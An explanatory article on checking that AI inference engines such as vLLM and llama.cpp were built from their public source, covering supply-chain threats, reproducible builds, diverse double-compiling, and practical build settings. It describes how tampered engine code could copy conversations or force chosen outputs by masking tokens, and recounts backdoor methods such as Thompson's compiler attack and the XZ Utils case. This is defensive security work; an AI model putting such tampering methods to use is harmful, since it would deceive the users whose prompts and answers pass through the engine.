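# Verifying AI inference engines and runtime libraries: independent compilation and authenticity checks

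## What an inference engine consists of and where it can be tampered with

An inference engine is the program that loads a trained AI model and computes its outputs. The model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. The engine reads the weights into memory, uses them to process a user's text, and turns the result back into text. vLLM and SGLang are engines for serving many users at once from data-centre hardware, while llama.cpp also runs on ordinary laptops. Most engines load additional compiled code from runtime libraries while they run. These libraries include PyTorch, which does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and the CUDA libraries, which let programs use NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs).

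Most people who run an inference engine install binaries that someone else compiled. The source code is usually public, but someone has to check that a particular binary was built from it. Verifying an engine means checking the files, how the publisher built them, and the program that ends up running. Checking the model's weights does not cover any of this. The engine controls what goes into the model and what comes out, so answers can be altered even when the model file matches its developer's release byte for byte.

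### From prompt to token

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the engine's code as of August 2025. The engine first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The request then waits in a queue until a scheduler picks it for the next step. The GPU then runs the model's arithmetic, called the forward pass, to score every token that could come next. A sampler picks one token according to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The engine appends the token, converts it to text, and checks whether to stop. If not, it runs another step. The engine keeps intermediate results in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for each new token.

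Several processes share this work. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, an API server receives and tokenizes requests, an engine core schedules them, and one worker per GPU loads the weights and runs the forward pass. A typical machine with four GPUs runs six processes.

Malicious code in these processes needs no access to the model developer and no change to the weights. The API server has every prompt in readable form, since network encryption protects a message only on its way there, so code in that process can copy whole conversations. Altering outputs is about as easy. vLLM already has a legitimate feature, guided decoding, that overrides the model's preferences: before the sampler runs, the engine sets the score of every disallowed token to minus infinity. In Gordic's toy example the only permitted answers are "Positive" and "Negative", so the first letter has to be P or N whatever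 the model computed. An attacker with control of that code could suppress a warning in the same way, or force a chosen string whenever a trigger phrase turns up. (The component that works out which tokens to allow is third-party code in any case.)

The Docker command in vLLM's *GPU* installation guide exposes the operator's access token for Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. It passes the token into the engine's container as an environment variable, which any code in the process can read. For Intel GPUs, the documented command also starts the container in privileged mode, which removes most of the isolation between the container and the host.

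### The layers of one installation

On an NVIDIA machine, a user can install vLLM with one command, `pip install vllm`, and start a model with a second. Percy Mattsson of Red Hat compared the install command to the tip of an iceberg in *pip install vllm* (2026).

The top layer is Python code, distributed as readable text that anyone can compare line by line with the public repository. Below it are compiled extensions in C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and a server component in Rust. These are distributed as machine code, which takes specialist skill to read. The extensions work only with the exact versions of CUDA and PyTorch that the project compiled them against. Even the same PyTorch version can break them if it was built with different settings, and the vLLM project tells users who want to keep their own PyTorch to build the engine from source. A user who distrusts the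 published PyTorch binary and replaces it therefore probably has to rebuild vLLM too.

PyTorch, the next layer, depends on libraries outside its own package. *vLLM and PyTorch Work Together to Improve the Developer Experience on aarch64* explains that the GPU version links dynamically to NVIDIA libraries such as cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and NCCL, which handles traffic between GPUs. PyTorch looks for these files on the machine when it starts, so checking that its package is intact does not verify the code that multiplies the matrices.

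The engine also uses GPU kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processor. Some are in vLLM's compiled extensions, and others come from FlashInfer, a separate kernel library. The user can download FlashInfer's kernels precompiled with an additional command. Otherwise, vLLM downloads and compiles kernels when it starts. A user's log in the vLLM forum thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?* shows NVIDIA's compiler processing part of FlashInfer's sampling code, which picks the next token, with the output directed to a hidden cache folder in the user's home directory. The compilation failed because a header file was missing. If it had succeeded, the engine would have run machine code that was not in any installed package, and comparing the package files with their published originals would have missed it.

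Much of the software beneath the compute kernels is closed source. When NVIDIA opened part of its driver in 2022, it said in an FAQ reprinted by TechPowerUp (2022) that user-mode components such as CUDA would stay closed and ship as prebuilt binaries. The open part is the lowest software layer, the modules that connect the driver to the Linux operating system. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced that the Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms would require these open modules. This makes less of the stack open than it may seem, because the user-space components are identical whichever modules a machine uses, according to NVIDIA's driver notes. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) also reports that many functions that AMD and Intel implement in the Linux kernel are, on NVIDIA hardware, in a large binary that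 runs on a processor inside the GPU.

An independent compilation can therefore replace the Python code, the extensions, PyTorch, the open GPU kernels and the driver's kernel modules. For the closed libraries and the firmware, an outsider can at most confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA published.

Other installed packages can also change the engine through vLLM's plugin system. According to Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin*, vLLM searches all installed packages for plugins at startup and runs what it finds before it loads the model. vLLM's *Plugin System* documentation confirms that this happens in every process. In vLLM's source code, the loading function runs every plugin unless the operator has set a variable, `VLLM_PLUGINS`, that lists the permitted names. vLLM (2025) recommended plugins to developers as a way to change the engine's behaviour without maintaining a modified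 copy of its code. Another package can therefore change what the engine does even when every file in the vLLM package is genuine.

An inference engine has many dependencies even without plugins. Mattsson's team works on AMD hardware, where one pairing of GPU software and PyTorch brings more than 25 packages that the team must build from source and keep compatible with each other. The team once shipped a build of xFormers, a library of routines for the attention step in language models, that contained no AMD GPU kernels because an environment variable was missing from the build container. The build succeeded and the package installed without errors. The fault surfaced only when vLLM hit a particular attention pattern on one type of GPU and crashed. This was an accident, but I would not expect a deliberate change to a binary to be noticed any sooner.

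### llama.cpp as a contrast

llama.cpp has far fewer layers. Debian's *README.md*, a copy of the project's introduction that the Linux distribution Debian ships, describes plain C and C++ code "without any dependencies". Compiling it for an ordinary processor takes two commands, according to the build guide, Debian's *build.md*. There is no Python environment to resolve and no PyTorch. The model comes as a single file in the GGUF format, which holds the weights together with the tokenizer settings and other metadata. On a machine without a GPU, a user who compiles llama.cpp has compiled nearly the whole engine.

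llama.cpp has few dependencies but is still a large program, with about 405,000 lines of C and C++ in Debian's early 2026 version. Using an NVIDIA GPU adds the CUDA toolkit and its closed libraries. By default, the build adapts to the hardware it runs on, so two people who compile the same source can get different files. Many users never see the source because they run llama.cpp inside the desktop applications Ollama or LM Studio.

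Not every operator can switch to llama.cpp, the engine that is easier to check. In *llama.cpp vs. vLLM* (2026), Cedric Clyburn of Red Hat compared the two engines running the same model on one data-centre GPU. They were about equally fast with a single user, but with 64 simultaneous users vLLM produced roughly 44 times as many tokens per second. Clyburn noted that the test favours vLLM's strengths, but serving many users is also the case in which one tampered engine reaches the most people.

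### From source repository to running process

A vLLM release begins as source code in a public repository. An automated service called the release pipeline takes a particular version of that code, adds the dependencies and runs the toolchain (the compilers, linkers and build tools that turn source into binaries). For Python software, the result is usually a wheel, a ready-to-install package that often contains compiled code. Many projects also publish a source distribution, an archive of source files for users who want to compile the software themselves. Its contents may differ from the public repository because it is packed in a separate step. The pipeline uploads these files to a registry, a public server from which installers fetch packages. Python's main registry is PyPI. The installer unpacks the wheel onto the user's disk, and the engine loads the files into memory when it starts.

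vLLM publishes a wheel for every change to its main branch, usually within an hour or two, so a malicious change could reach users of these development builds within a few hours.

Two tools, hashes and signatures, recur at almost every stage. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file by a fixed formula. With SHA-256, a common formula, a file containing only the word "hello" gives a 64-character value beginning `2cf24dba`, while a file containing only "Hello" gives one beginning `185f8db3`. A user who expected the first value and computes the second knows that the files differ, but not what changed, who changed it, or why. A publisher computes a signature from a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those bytes.

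SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework for software publishers, maps the points at which an attacker can enter this chain. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives a real case for each, mostly from outside AI:

| Stage | What the attacker does | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Adds harmful code with valid access, or breaks into the server | A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, redirected funds; an intruder added two changes to the programming language PHP |
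| Dependencies | Corrupts a component that the project takes from others | event-stream, a JavaScript library, pulled in a malicious package whose public source showed no matching change |
| Choice of source | Builds the release from something other than the public source | The Great Suspender, a browser extension |
| Build machine | Inserts code during compilation | SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software |
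| Publication | Uploads a false file with stolen credentials | Codecov, a service for measuring test coverage |
| Distribution | Serves altered copies from a mirror | A researcher ran mirrors of popular registries and could have done so |
| Package selection | Offers a malicious package under a similar name | An imitation of Browserify, a JavaScript tool |

Most of the checking falls under the dependency row, because each dependency has its own repository, build machine and registry account, and SLSA applies the same list of threats to every dependency. vLLM's build, for example, fetches NVIDIA's CUTLASS code from GitHub before it compiles anything.

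Package selection is also harder for AI software than the Browserify case suggests, because GPU builds often come from several registries at once. If a user adds vLLM's own package index, the standard installer, pip, pools it with PyPI and takes the highest version number from either. In 2024, You ran into a related problem on a machine with an ARM processor. After he had installed a GPU build of PyTorch, another package's version requirement could make pip replace this central library with a build from PyPI that lacked GPU support, with no error message. This was an accident of packaging, and PyTorch 2.11 fixed that case in 2026 by publishing the GPU build on PyPI.

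Plugins and freshly compiled kernels also enter the engine after installation, and whole libraries can too. vLLM's Docker image has a setting for older NVIDIA drivers that changes the library search path, so that the process loads a different set of CUDA files before it loads PyTorch. Anyone who can set that path on a server can point it at their own files.

### Four questions

Much confusion about "verified" software comes from treating four separate questions as one.

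1. Who published this file? A signature can answer this, if the user knows whose key to expect. It would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, whose malicious updates came from the real publisher.
2. Which source did the publisher build it from? The answer can come from a signed record of the build, or from a reproducible build, which gives identical bytes to anyone who repeats it in the specified environment.
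3. Is that source benign? Somebody has to read it or test it. The SushiSwap contractor's change was in the source itself, so a perfectly faithful build would have delivered it intact.
4. Is this file what is running now? The plugin system, the kernel cache and the library search path can each make the answer no, even on a machine where every file of the vLLM package is genuine. For somebody who uses a model over the internet the question is harder still, since the file and the process are both on a computer that belongs to someone else.

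## What a matching independent build proves

A signature can identify who published a binary, but not which source code the publisher compiled. An outsider can check by compiling the claimed source on another machine and comparing the result with the published binary. If the two files are identical, the published binary very likely came from that source, though how likely depends on what the two builds had in common.

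### The definition

The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* gives the standard definition: a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts. The artifacts are the files people use, such as executables and packages, and usually not the build logs. The publisher decides which features of the environment matter, typically ones such as dependency versions, build settings and the machine's language setting.

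The words "any party" are essential because a project that compiles twice on its own server and gets the same file has shown only that its build is deterministic. A server with a corrupted compiler could pass that test every time. In the mailing list thread *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary*, one contributor proposed calling this a "repeatable build" instead.

People disagree about whether a reproducible build has to use the same environment. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), requires only the same source and adds that information about the environment is usually needed. The case for this wording, made in another message in the mailing-list thread, is that a rebuild of Debian's Firefox in a different environment should surely count if it produces Debian's bytes. It should, and such a match is stronger evidence than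 one from identical environments because the two builds shared less. A mismatch is weaker evidence, though, since any difference between the environments might explain it.

### What follows from a match

Suppose a publisher releases a vLLM wheel, and an outsider who compiles the stated source on her own machine gets a file with the same hash. If an intruder had inserted code on the publisher's build machine alone, as happened at SolarWinds, her file would lack that code and the hashes would differ. The match rules out this attack without anyone having to read machine code.

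The inference needs four premises:

1. The outsider really compiled the source and did not just copy the published hash.
2. She compiled the same source that reviewers have read.
3. Users install the same file that she compared.
4. Nothing that both builds relied on inserted the same change into both.

Users can remove any doubt about an outside rebuilder's honesty by rebuilding the software themselves, or reduce it by consulting several rebuilders. They can determine whether they have the right file by comparing hashes. It is much harder to establish that reviewers read the right source and that the builds shared no corrupted tool.

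### What follows from a mismatch

A mismatch proves much less. It may have a harmless cause. *Reproducible Builds*, a chapter in the manual of the compiler project GNU Mes, explains that the build may have written the time, the user's name or a directory name into the binary. To conclude that somebody tampered with the file, one has to know that the build is deterministic and that both parties used the right source and settings. Even then, the independent builder's copy could be the altered one.

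In *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) set out this logic for ordinary software before extending it to quantum circuits. They argue that if the builds don't match, we can't say anything about the link between source and binary, so trusting the binary is unjustified. Even a small difference can be unsafe, they add, because one bit can be enough for an attack. On common PC processors, for example, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" can differ in a single bit, and changing that bit can make a program accept exactly the passwords it should refuse.

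### Thompson's compiler attack

Two builders who use the same compiler share a program that can alter everything they compile. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how far this can go. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the lecture on receiving the Turing Award, and he credited the idea to an Air Force review of an earlier system. The attack works like this:

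1. Thompson starts with a program that prints a copy of its own source. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code along with it.
2. He then uses the fact that the C compiler is itself a C program, which an earlier version of the compiler translates. A programmer who wants the compiler to recognise `\v` as the vertical tab character first writes its numeric code, 11, into the source and compiles. After that he can replace the 11 with `\v`. The number is now in no source file, but every new compiler binary inherits it from the last.
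3. Next, Thompson adds two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognises the source of the Unix login program and makes the compiled program accept a secret password. The other recognises the source of the compiler and inserts both pieces again.
4. He compiles this version once, installs the binary, and deletes the added code from the source.

From then on, anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong. Recompiling both doesn't help, since the only compiler available inserts the backdoor again.

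In 2023 a programming blogger asked Thompson for the original backdoor code and ran it in a simulator of 1970s Unix. The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, according to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the backdoored one 12,918. After a full rebuild of the compiler and the login program from clean source, the password "codenih" still opened the administrator's account.

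Thompson induced another group at Bell Labs to copy his backdoored compiler, and accounts differ on whether they detected the backdoor. The standard story is that nobody ever did. According to research!rsc, a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth and eventually stopped the backdoor from reproducing. Thompson recalled in 2023 that they stopped it without finding out what the backdoor was.

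If two outsiders rebuild a vLLM release to check it, and both use a compiler that inserts hidden code, they can get identical files that both contain that code. The two main defenses are to check the compiler against an unrelated one, or to build a new compiler starting from a program small enough to read.

### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested checking one compiler with another in a short post in 1998. Wheeler developed the idea in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), proved it formally under stated assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

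For example, a defender might have a suspect binary of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, and the source it supposedly came from. The defender also has Intel's C compiler, which a different organisation developed.

1. Intel's compiler compiles the GCC source. The result is a working GCC, but its bytes differ from the suspect's because Intel's compiler translates C differently.
2. This new GCC compiles the GCC source again.
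3. The defender compares the result with the suspect binary, byte for byte.

The two files should match because programs compiled correctly from the same source behave the same way, even if their machine code differs. A compiler's job is to turn source into bytes, so both copies of GCC should produce the same bytes from the same source. If the suspect inherited a backdoor from a corrupted ancestor, the copy that came through Intel's compiler won't have it, and the two files will differ.

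The general form allows for a suspect that an older or different compiler built. Write compile(*s*, *c*) for the output of compiler *c* on source *s*. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> be the suspect, *s*<sub>A</sub> its source, *s*<sub>P</sub> the source of the compiler that supposedly built it, and *c*<sub>T</sub> the trusted compiler. Then:

- stage 1 = compile(*s*<sub>P</sub>, *c*<sub>T</sub>)
- stage 2 = compile(*s*<sub>A</sub>, stage 1)
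- the test is whether stage 2 = *c*<sub>A</sub>

In the GCC example, *s*<sub>P</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> are the same.

A compiler counts as "trusted" here if the defender has good reason to believe it contains nothing that would affect this particular compilation. It can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. It must also give the source the meaning its programmers intended, the compiler under test must be deterministic, and the machines that run the test and compare the files must be sound. Under these assumptions, Wheeler proved that a match means the compiler under test corresponds exactly to its source. He also proved that an uncorrupted compiler will always match under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, though it doesn't show which one.

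That search can take a long time, as it did in his first demonstration. He used GCC to check tcc, a small C compiler, and the files did not match. He eventually traced the difference to two faults in tcc. It mishandled one kind of number conversion, and it left two bytes of padding unset when it stored certain constants. With both patched, the files were identical.

The second demonstration used two Lisp compilers, one of them malicious. Both could reproduce themselves, and both compiled a factorial function correctly, so the malicious one would have passed ordinary tests. Diverse double-compiling produced a match for the clean compiler but not for the malicious one, and the list of differences pointed to code that looked for a login program.

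Wheeler wanted to check the GCC binary that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. He instead compiled GCC 3.0.4 himself and tested that, with Intel's compiler as the trusted one. The files differed again, this time because GCC's build procedure copied one library from the previous stage instead of recompiling it. After he corrected the procedure, every byte matched. The experiment shows that the method works on a large production compiler, but it is not evidence that any copy of GCC that people had installed was clean. It also covered only the C compiler, not the assembler, the linker or the operating system.

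An attacker can defeat the method by corrupting the trusted compiler in exactly the same way as the suspect one. Wheeler thinks the defender has the advantage, because the defender can choose the trusted compiler late, use several, or write one and keep it secret. The attacker would have to corrupt all of them beforehand. An attacker could also put malicious code into the source of a single compiler release and delete it from the next, so Wheeler recommends testing each release before anyone compiles with it.

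A more basic obstacle for AI software is that diverse double-compiling requires the compiler's source code. CUDA's compiler is closed-source, so outsiders cannot apply the technique to the compiler that produces vLLM's GPU code.

### Bootstrapping from a small seed

The other reply to Thompson is to build a compiler without using an existing one. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) starts with a tiny handwritten program that only converts hexadecimal text into binary. With that program one can build a simple assembler, then a better one, and eventually a C compiler, using only tools from earlier steps at each stage.

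Guix, a Linux distribution that builds its packages this way, has reduced its starting binary to 357 bytes (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). A person can check every instruction in a binary that small by hand. But someone must still read the source code for the later steps, and trust the processor and operating system that run the build. Thompson warned that backdoors become harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in the processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find.

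The Go compiler never has to compile itself, because each release is built with an earlier one. Anyone can start from Go 1.4, which is written in C, and build forward to the current release. This removes the loop within Go that Thompson's attack depends on, but the builder must still trust the C compiler that builds Go 1.4.

A large seed gives much less protection. Malka, Sharma and Monperrus (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, attacked NixOS, which also builds its packages from a set of starting binaries. They tampered with one of these, GNU strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs and never handles source code. During the build, the altered strip inserted its payload into each new strip compiled from clean source, and the last of these could then infect ordinary packages. The build produced a complete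 graphical installer without any failures, and nearly every binary in it had a backdoor. Diverse double-compiling of the C compiler alone would not have caught this, because the tampering was in strip.

### What independence means

A numerical example shows what such a shared component does to the argument. Suppose three builders each compile an engine, and a user accepts the binary only if all three agree. An attacker has a 5 per cent chance of controlling each builder and would make the same change on every one. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three agree on the bad binary is

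0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. Now suppose that all three start from the same base image, a ready-made set of system files and tools, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has compromised it. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101,

or about one in 99. The shared image makes the check roughly 81 times weaker, even though it is five times less likely to be compromised than any single builder.

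Adding a fourth builder hardly helps if the builders share an image. The risk stays at 0.0100, whereas with full independence it would fall to about one in 160,000. Accepting a match between any two of three independent builders, instead of requiring all three to agree, makes the risk 58 times as high, at 0.00725.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the arithmetic still shows that the number of builders matters less than what they share. Apache Software Foundation guidance similarly ties the added confidence to builds on "independently-managed infrastructure". Separate management is not enough, though, if the administrators all download the same tools. Three people might compile vLLM on their own computers, in different countries, with the same PyTorch wheel, the same NVIDIA compiler and the same copy of CUTLASS from GitHub. Their agreement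 would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with vLLM's own build machine, but no evidence about whether anyone had tampered with PyTorch, the compiler or CUTLASS.

In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same specification and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler argues that this does not undermine diverse double-compiling, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. The same reasoning applies to rebuilds, where a common supplier is a much greater concern than coincidence.

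Builders can't simply use different compilers, however, because their binaries would then differ even if no compiler was compromised. They can instead get the same version of the same compiler in different ways. For example, one might install GCC from a distribution while another bootstraps it from a small seed. If the two copies of GCC behave identically, the engines they compile can still match, and a backdoor in the distribution's copy would make the engines differ.

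### Checking a binary and replacing it

People compile an engine themselves for two purposes. Some want to check the published binary, which requires an identical file or an explanation for every difference. Others want to run their own build instead of the published one, so their file doesn't have to match anything. Someone who compiles llama.cpp with settings for her own processor will normally get a file that nobody else has. For that file, she no longer has to trust the publisher's build machine, the registry or the download mirrors, but she still has to trust the source and the toolchain.

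Users who replace a published binary with their own build protect only themselves, and doing so won't reveal that the published binary was bad. Comparing an independent build with the published binary helps everyone who installs that file, and a third party can do it after the release. An organisation that compiles an engine centrally and distributes it to its staff becomes a publisher itself. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that relying on one trusted builder "simply moves the best point of attack".

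A matching rebuild rules out tampering confined to the publisher's build machine. The blog post *Reproducible Builds* (2024) argues that reproducible builds have no impact on supply-chain security and take a great deal of time, energy and resources. The first claim is wrong in general, but it is close to right for an operator who always replaces the published binary, since exact reproducibility adds little to the safety of a file he compiled himself.

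The objection is stronger as a description of current practice. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi agree that reproducibility alone does not benefit end users. Someone also has to rebuild the software, and installers have to warn about or block files that fail the check. In 2025 they knew of very few independent verifiers and of no package manager or app store that used the results.

Some of the missing infrastructure now exists. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports on reproduce.debian.net, a server that monitors Debian's official packages and tries to rebuild them. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that collects signed hashes from separate builders in the NixOS community and had already received more than 150,000 reports. The reports still go through one central server. Even when an inference engine's build is reproducible, most users currently have no easy way to learn whether anyone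 has checked it.

### Malicious source and the XZ Utils backdoor

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the source is safe, because honest builders reproduce malicious code too. Reviewers can at least find a change like the SushiSwap contractor's, since it is in the source. Finding it depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "the source", and in 2024 an attacker exploited a case where they didn't.

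XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of its maintainer and the right to publish releases. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on his test machines were using too much processor time. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the affected library and 0.3 seconds without it. The login server didn't use XZ directly, but Debian and some other distributions had modified the server to work with another system component, which loaded XZ's library, liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that the server uses to check login keys, which let whoever held the right key run commands on the machine.

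The attacker split the code between two places. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as damaged or compressed files for testing. The instructions that unpacked these files and added them to the build were only in the release archives of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Someone reading the repository would have found odd test data but nothing that used it. Many distributions compiled from the archives.

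Reproducible Builds accepts either a repository checkout or an archive as source code, so a build from either could qualify as reproducible. Malka suggests compiling from both and comparing the binaries as a test. Comparing the source files directly would raise too many false alarms, because legitimate archives often contain generated files, such as manuals and configuration scripts, that normally don't change the finished program.

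The details of the attack complicate the test. According to Freund, the script altered the build only on 64-bit Intel-type processors under Linux, with GCC and the GNU linker, and only while building a Debian or RPM package (the format Fedora uses). These conditions, together with Malka's finding that XZ builds reproducibly, imply the following results:

| Builds compared | Expected result |
|---|---|
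| Archive and archive, both as Debian packages | Identical, both with the backdoor |
| Archive and repository, both as Debian packages | Different |
| Archive and repository, both outside Debian and RPM packaging | Identical, both clean |

Only comparing the archive with the repository under the conditions the attacker had chosen would have exposed the backdoor. Malka proposed the test for NixOS, which uses neither package format. NixOS had also shipped the malicious release, because it builds XZ so early in its bootstrap that the tools for compiling from the repository are not yet available. If the attacker had also put the missing instructions into the repository, all three comparisons would have produced identical files.

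Projects can reduce the ambiguity by making the archive reproducible, as the database PostgreSQL does, so that anyone can confirm it came from the repository. Inference engines have a further problem. vLLM's build, for example, downloads code from other repositories while it runs. Practitioners at a 2025 summit disagreed about whether a reproducible build may fetch anything over the network, according to Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*. They did agree to drop from the definition the requirement that a person be able to verify the inputs. Under that definition, a build that packs NVIDIA's closed libraries into a container can be fully reproducible even though no outsider has read their source.

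"Source" is even harder to define for model weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines them: the training code and data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software and the hardware. If a developer releases only the weights, outsiders can't confirm how they were produced. Successfully rebuilding an engine therefore traces the program back to its source, but not the model it loads.

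## How to compile an inference engine independently

Two commands compile llama.cpp, which is enough for someone who only wants to run her own copy. Comparing that copy with anyone else's takes more work, because the build adapts to the machine's processor and installed libraries and records directory names. Since May 2026, the build has also downloaded one prebuilt component. The builder has to find each of these factors and either hold it constant or turn it off.

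### Choosing the source

llama.cpp's releases have tags such as b9190. A tag is only a label, and anyone who controls the repository can move it to different code. The builder therefore looks up the commit behind the tag and writes down its full 40-character identifier, which Git computes from the files and their history. (Git still mostly uses SHA-1 for this, an old hash function for which researchers have produced collisions, though Git rejects files made with the known method.) Docker's build tool can also go on using an old copy after a branch or tag has moved, as vLLM's instructions warn. A full identifier always selects the same revision.

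The commit identifier doesn't show that the builder has the same code as everyone else, because a commit in a false repository would also have a valid identifier. She can compare her identifier with the one a colleague sees on another network, or compare the source archive's hash with the one a Linux distribution recorded for that release.

### Obtaining the dependencies

llama.cpp keeps several small third-party libraries in its own repository, so the commit identifier covers them. Other components come from the machine or the network. If the development files for OpenSSL, an encryption library, are present, the build includes support for encrypted connections. If they are missing, it leaves that support out and still succeeds. llama.cpp's build guide, as it stood in September 2026, also has an option for AMD server processors that downloads and compiles a library called ZenDNN.

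The web interface is the largest exception. The repository contained its prebuilt files until May 2026, when *webui* (allozaur, 2026) moved them to a storage area on Hugging Face. A default build now looks for a local copy and downloads the files if it finds none. It first requests the version that matches its own build number, and if that is missing, it takes whichever version is labelled "latest". This happened on the day of the change, when an automated build requested version 1 and then fell back to "latest". A later change, *cmake/ui : refactor the build* (aldehir), added the closest tagged release as a candidate. Builds of the same commit on different days can still contain different interfaces.

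The interface is JavaScript that runs in the user's browser and handles every prompt and answer, so it matters as much as the compiled code. The build verifies the interface files' checksums, but the project's own build service generates both the files and the checksums, so checking them can detect a damaged download but not a compromised service.

The builder can leave the interface out or compile it with Node.js, which adds JavaScript dependencies. A recipe for Gentoo (2026), a Linux distribution whose users compile most of their software, instead downloads the four prebuilt files, fixes their version and checks them against recorded hashes. This ensures that every user gets the same files, but nobody has shown that they match the interface's source.

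Once all the inputs are on disk, the builder disconnects the build from the network. Most missing files will then cause an error. But if the web interface fails to download, llama.cpp may only print a warning and build without it, so the builder also needs to read the log.

### Fixing the toolchain

llama.cpp's release pipeline does not fix its compiler version. It builds the PC version on Ubuntu 22.04, according to Debian's *release.yml*, a copy of the workflow from February 2026. Another copy, on Hugging Face, shows that the pipeline refreshes Ubuntu's package list and installs the standard compiler package without a version number. The release gets whatever Ubuntu offers that day.

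An independent builder can start from a container image identified by hash, since the contents behind a name like `ubuntu:22.04` change over time. She can then install the compiler from one of the package archives that Debian and Ubuntu keep by date. If she records the image hash and the archive date, someone else can recreate the environment years later.

She also has to deal with ccache, which saves compiled pieces and reuses them. llama.cpp uses it by default, according to Mintlify's *build options*. If her second build reuses pieces from the first, the two will match even if the compiler's output varies between runs, so the test is worthless. The official pipeline also keeps a ccache between runs, so a release can contain pieces from an earlier run, and a corrupted piece could reach the next release even after someone had cleaned the build machine.

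### Settings that make builds comparable

A minimal build without the web interface might look like this:

```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --format=%ct)
export CFLAGS="-ffile-prefix-map=$PWD=."
export CXXFLAGS="$CFLAGS"
cmake -B build \
  -DCMAKE_BUILD_TYPE=Release \
  -DGGML_NATIVE=OFF \
  -DGGML_CCACHE=OFF \
  -DLLAMA_BUILD_UI=OFF \
  -DLLAMA_USE_PREBUILT_UI=OFF \
  -DCMAKE_INSTALL_RPATH='$ORIGIN' \
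  -DCMAKE_BUILD_WITH_INSTALL_RPATH=ON
cmake --build build
```

The `GGML_NATIVE` setting has the largest effect. It is on by default and lets the compiler use every instruction the local processor supports, so the resulting binary may crash on an older machine. For NVIDIA hardware, the default build likewise targets whichever GPUs are connected during the build. The builder can turn the setting off and list the GPU generations she wants.

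Tools that support the widely used `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` convention write the given time into their output instead of the current time. Here it is the time of the commit. The `-ffile-prefix-map` option replaces the name of the working directory, which the compiler otherwise writes into error messages and debugging data. The two `RPATH` settings, which the official pipeline also uses, make each program look for its libraries in its own folder, so that the binary doesn't contain the location of the build folder.

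llama.cpp also writes a build number and a commit label into its programs. It gets the number by counting commits, so a shallow download with only the latest commit produces 1. Debian's build recipe from August 2026 sets the number from the package version and the label to the word "Debian", while the Gentoo recipe sets the number to 1. Their binaries would differ in these places even if everything else were the same.

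Other causes of differing builds include the owner and permissions of files in an archive, the machine's language setting, and the order in which parallel jobs finish. A single one is enough to make the whole build differ (*reproducible builds in language package managers*, 2026). The developers of the Go programming language removed ten such causes from their toolchain, and since 2023 its output has been the same on any operating system or processor. Andrew Ayer, an outsider, has rebuilt more than 2,672 Go toolchain releases, and every one matched. No one has shown nearly as much for an inference engine, but Go's result took deliberate effort by the publisher.

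### Building twice and reading the differences

The second build should vary every condition that isn't supposed to affect the output. The builder uses a different directory, user name, time, system language and number of processor cores, because building twice under the same conditions would hide most of the problems above. She then compares the hashes of the files from the two builds. If they differ, diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project, can show where. It unpacks archives and executables layer by layer and prints the differences as readable text where it can.

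Debian's llama.cpp package provides a real case. In September 2025, Lamb (2025), in *Bug#1113813*, reported that two builds disagreed about the manual page of llama-bench, the engine's speed-testing tool:

```
 -t, --threads <n>
-(default: 16)
+(default: 12)
```

Debian generates these pages by running each new program and saving its help text. That text included the default number of threads, which was the build machine's number of processor cores, so the pages could differ between machines. Lamb's patch replaced the number with fixed text in the code that most llama.cpp programs use to read their options. In January 2026, Reinholdtsen (2026) pointed out in *Bug#1113813* that the page for llama-bench, which the report was about, still differed. The package's maintainer, Kastner (2026), found in *Bug#1113813* that llama-bench reads its options with separate code, so the patch had fixed only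 the other programs' pages. The current patch changes both places. Debian's *Package* page notes that the build itself was reproducible all along.

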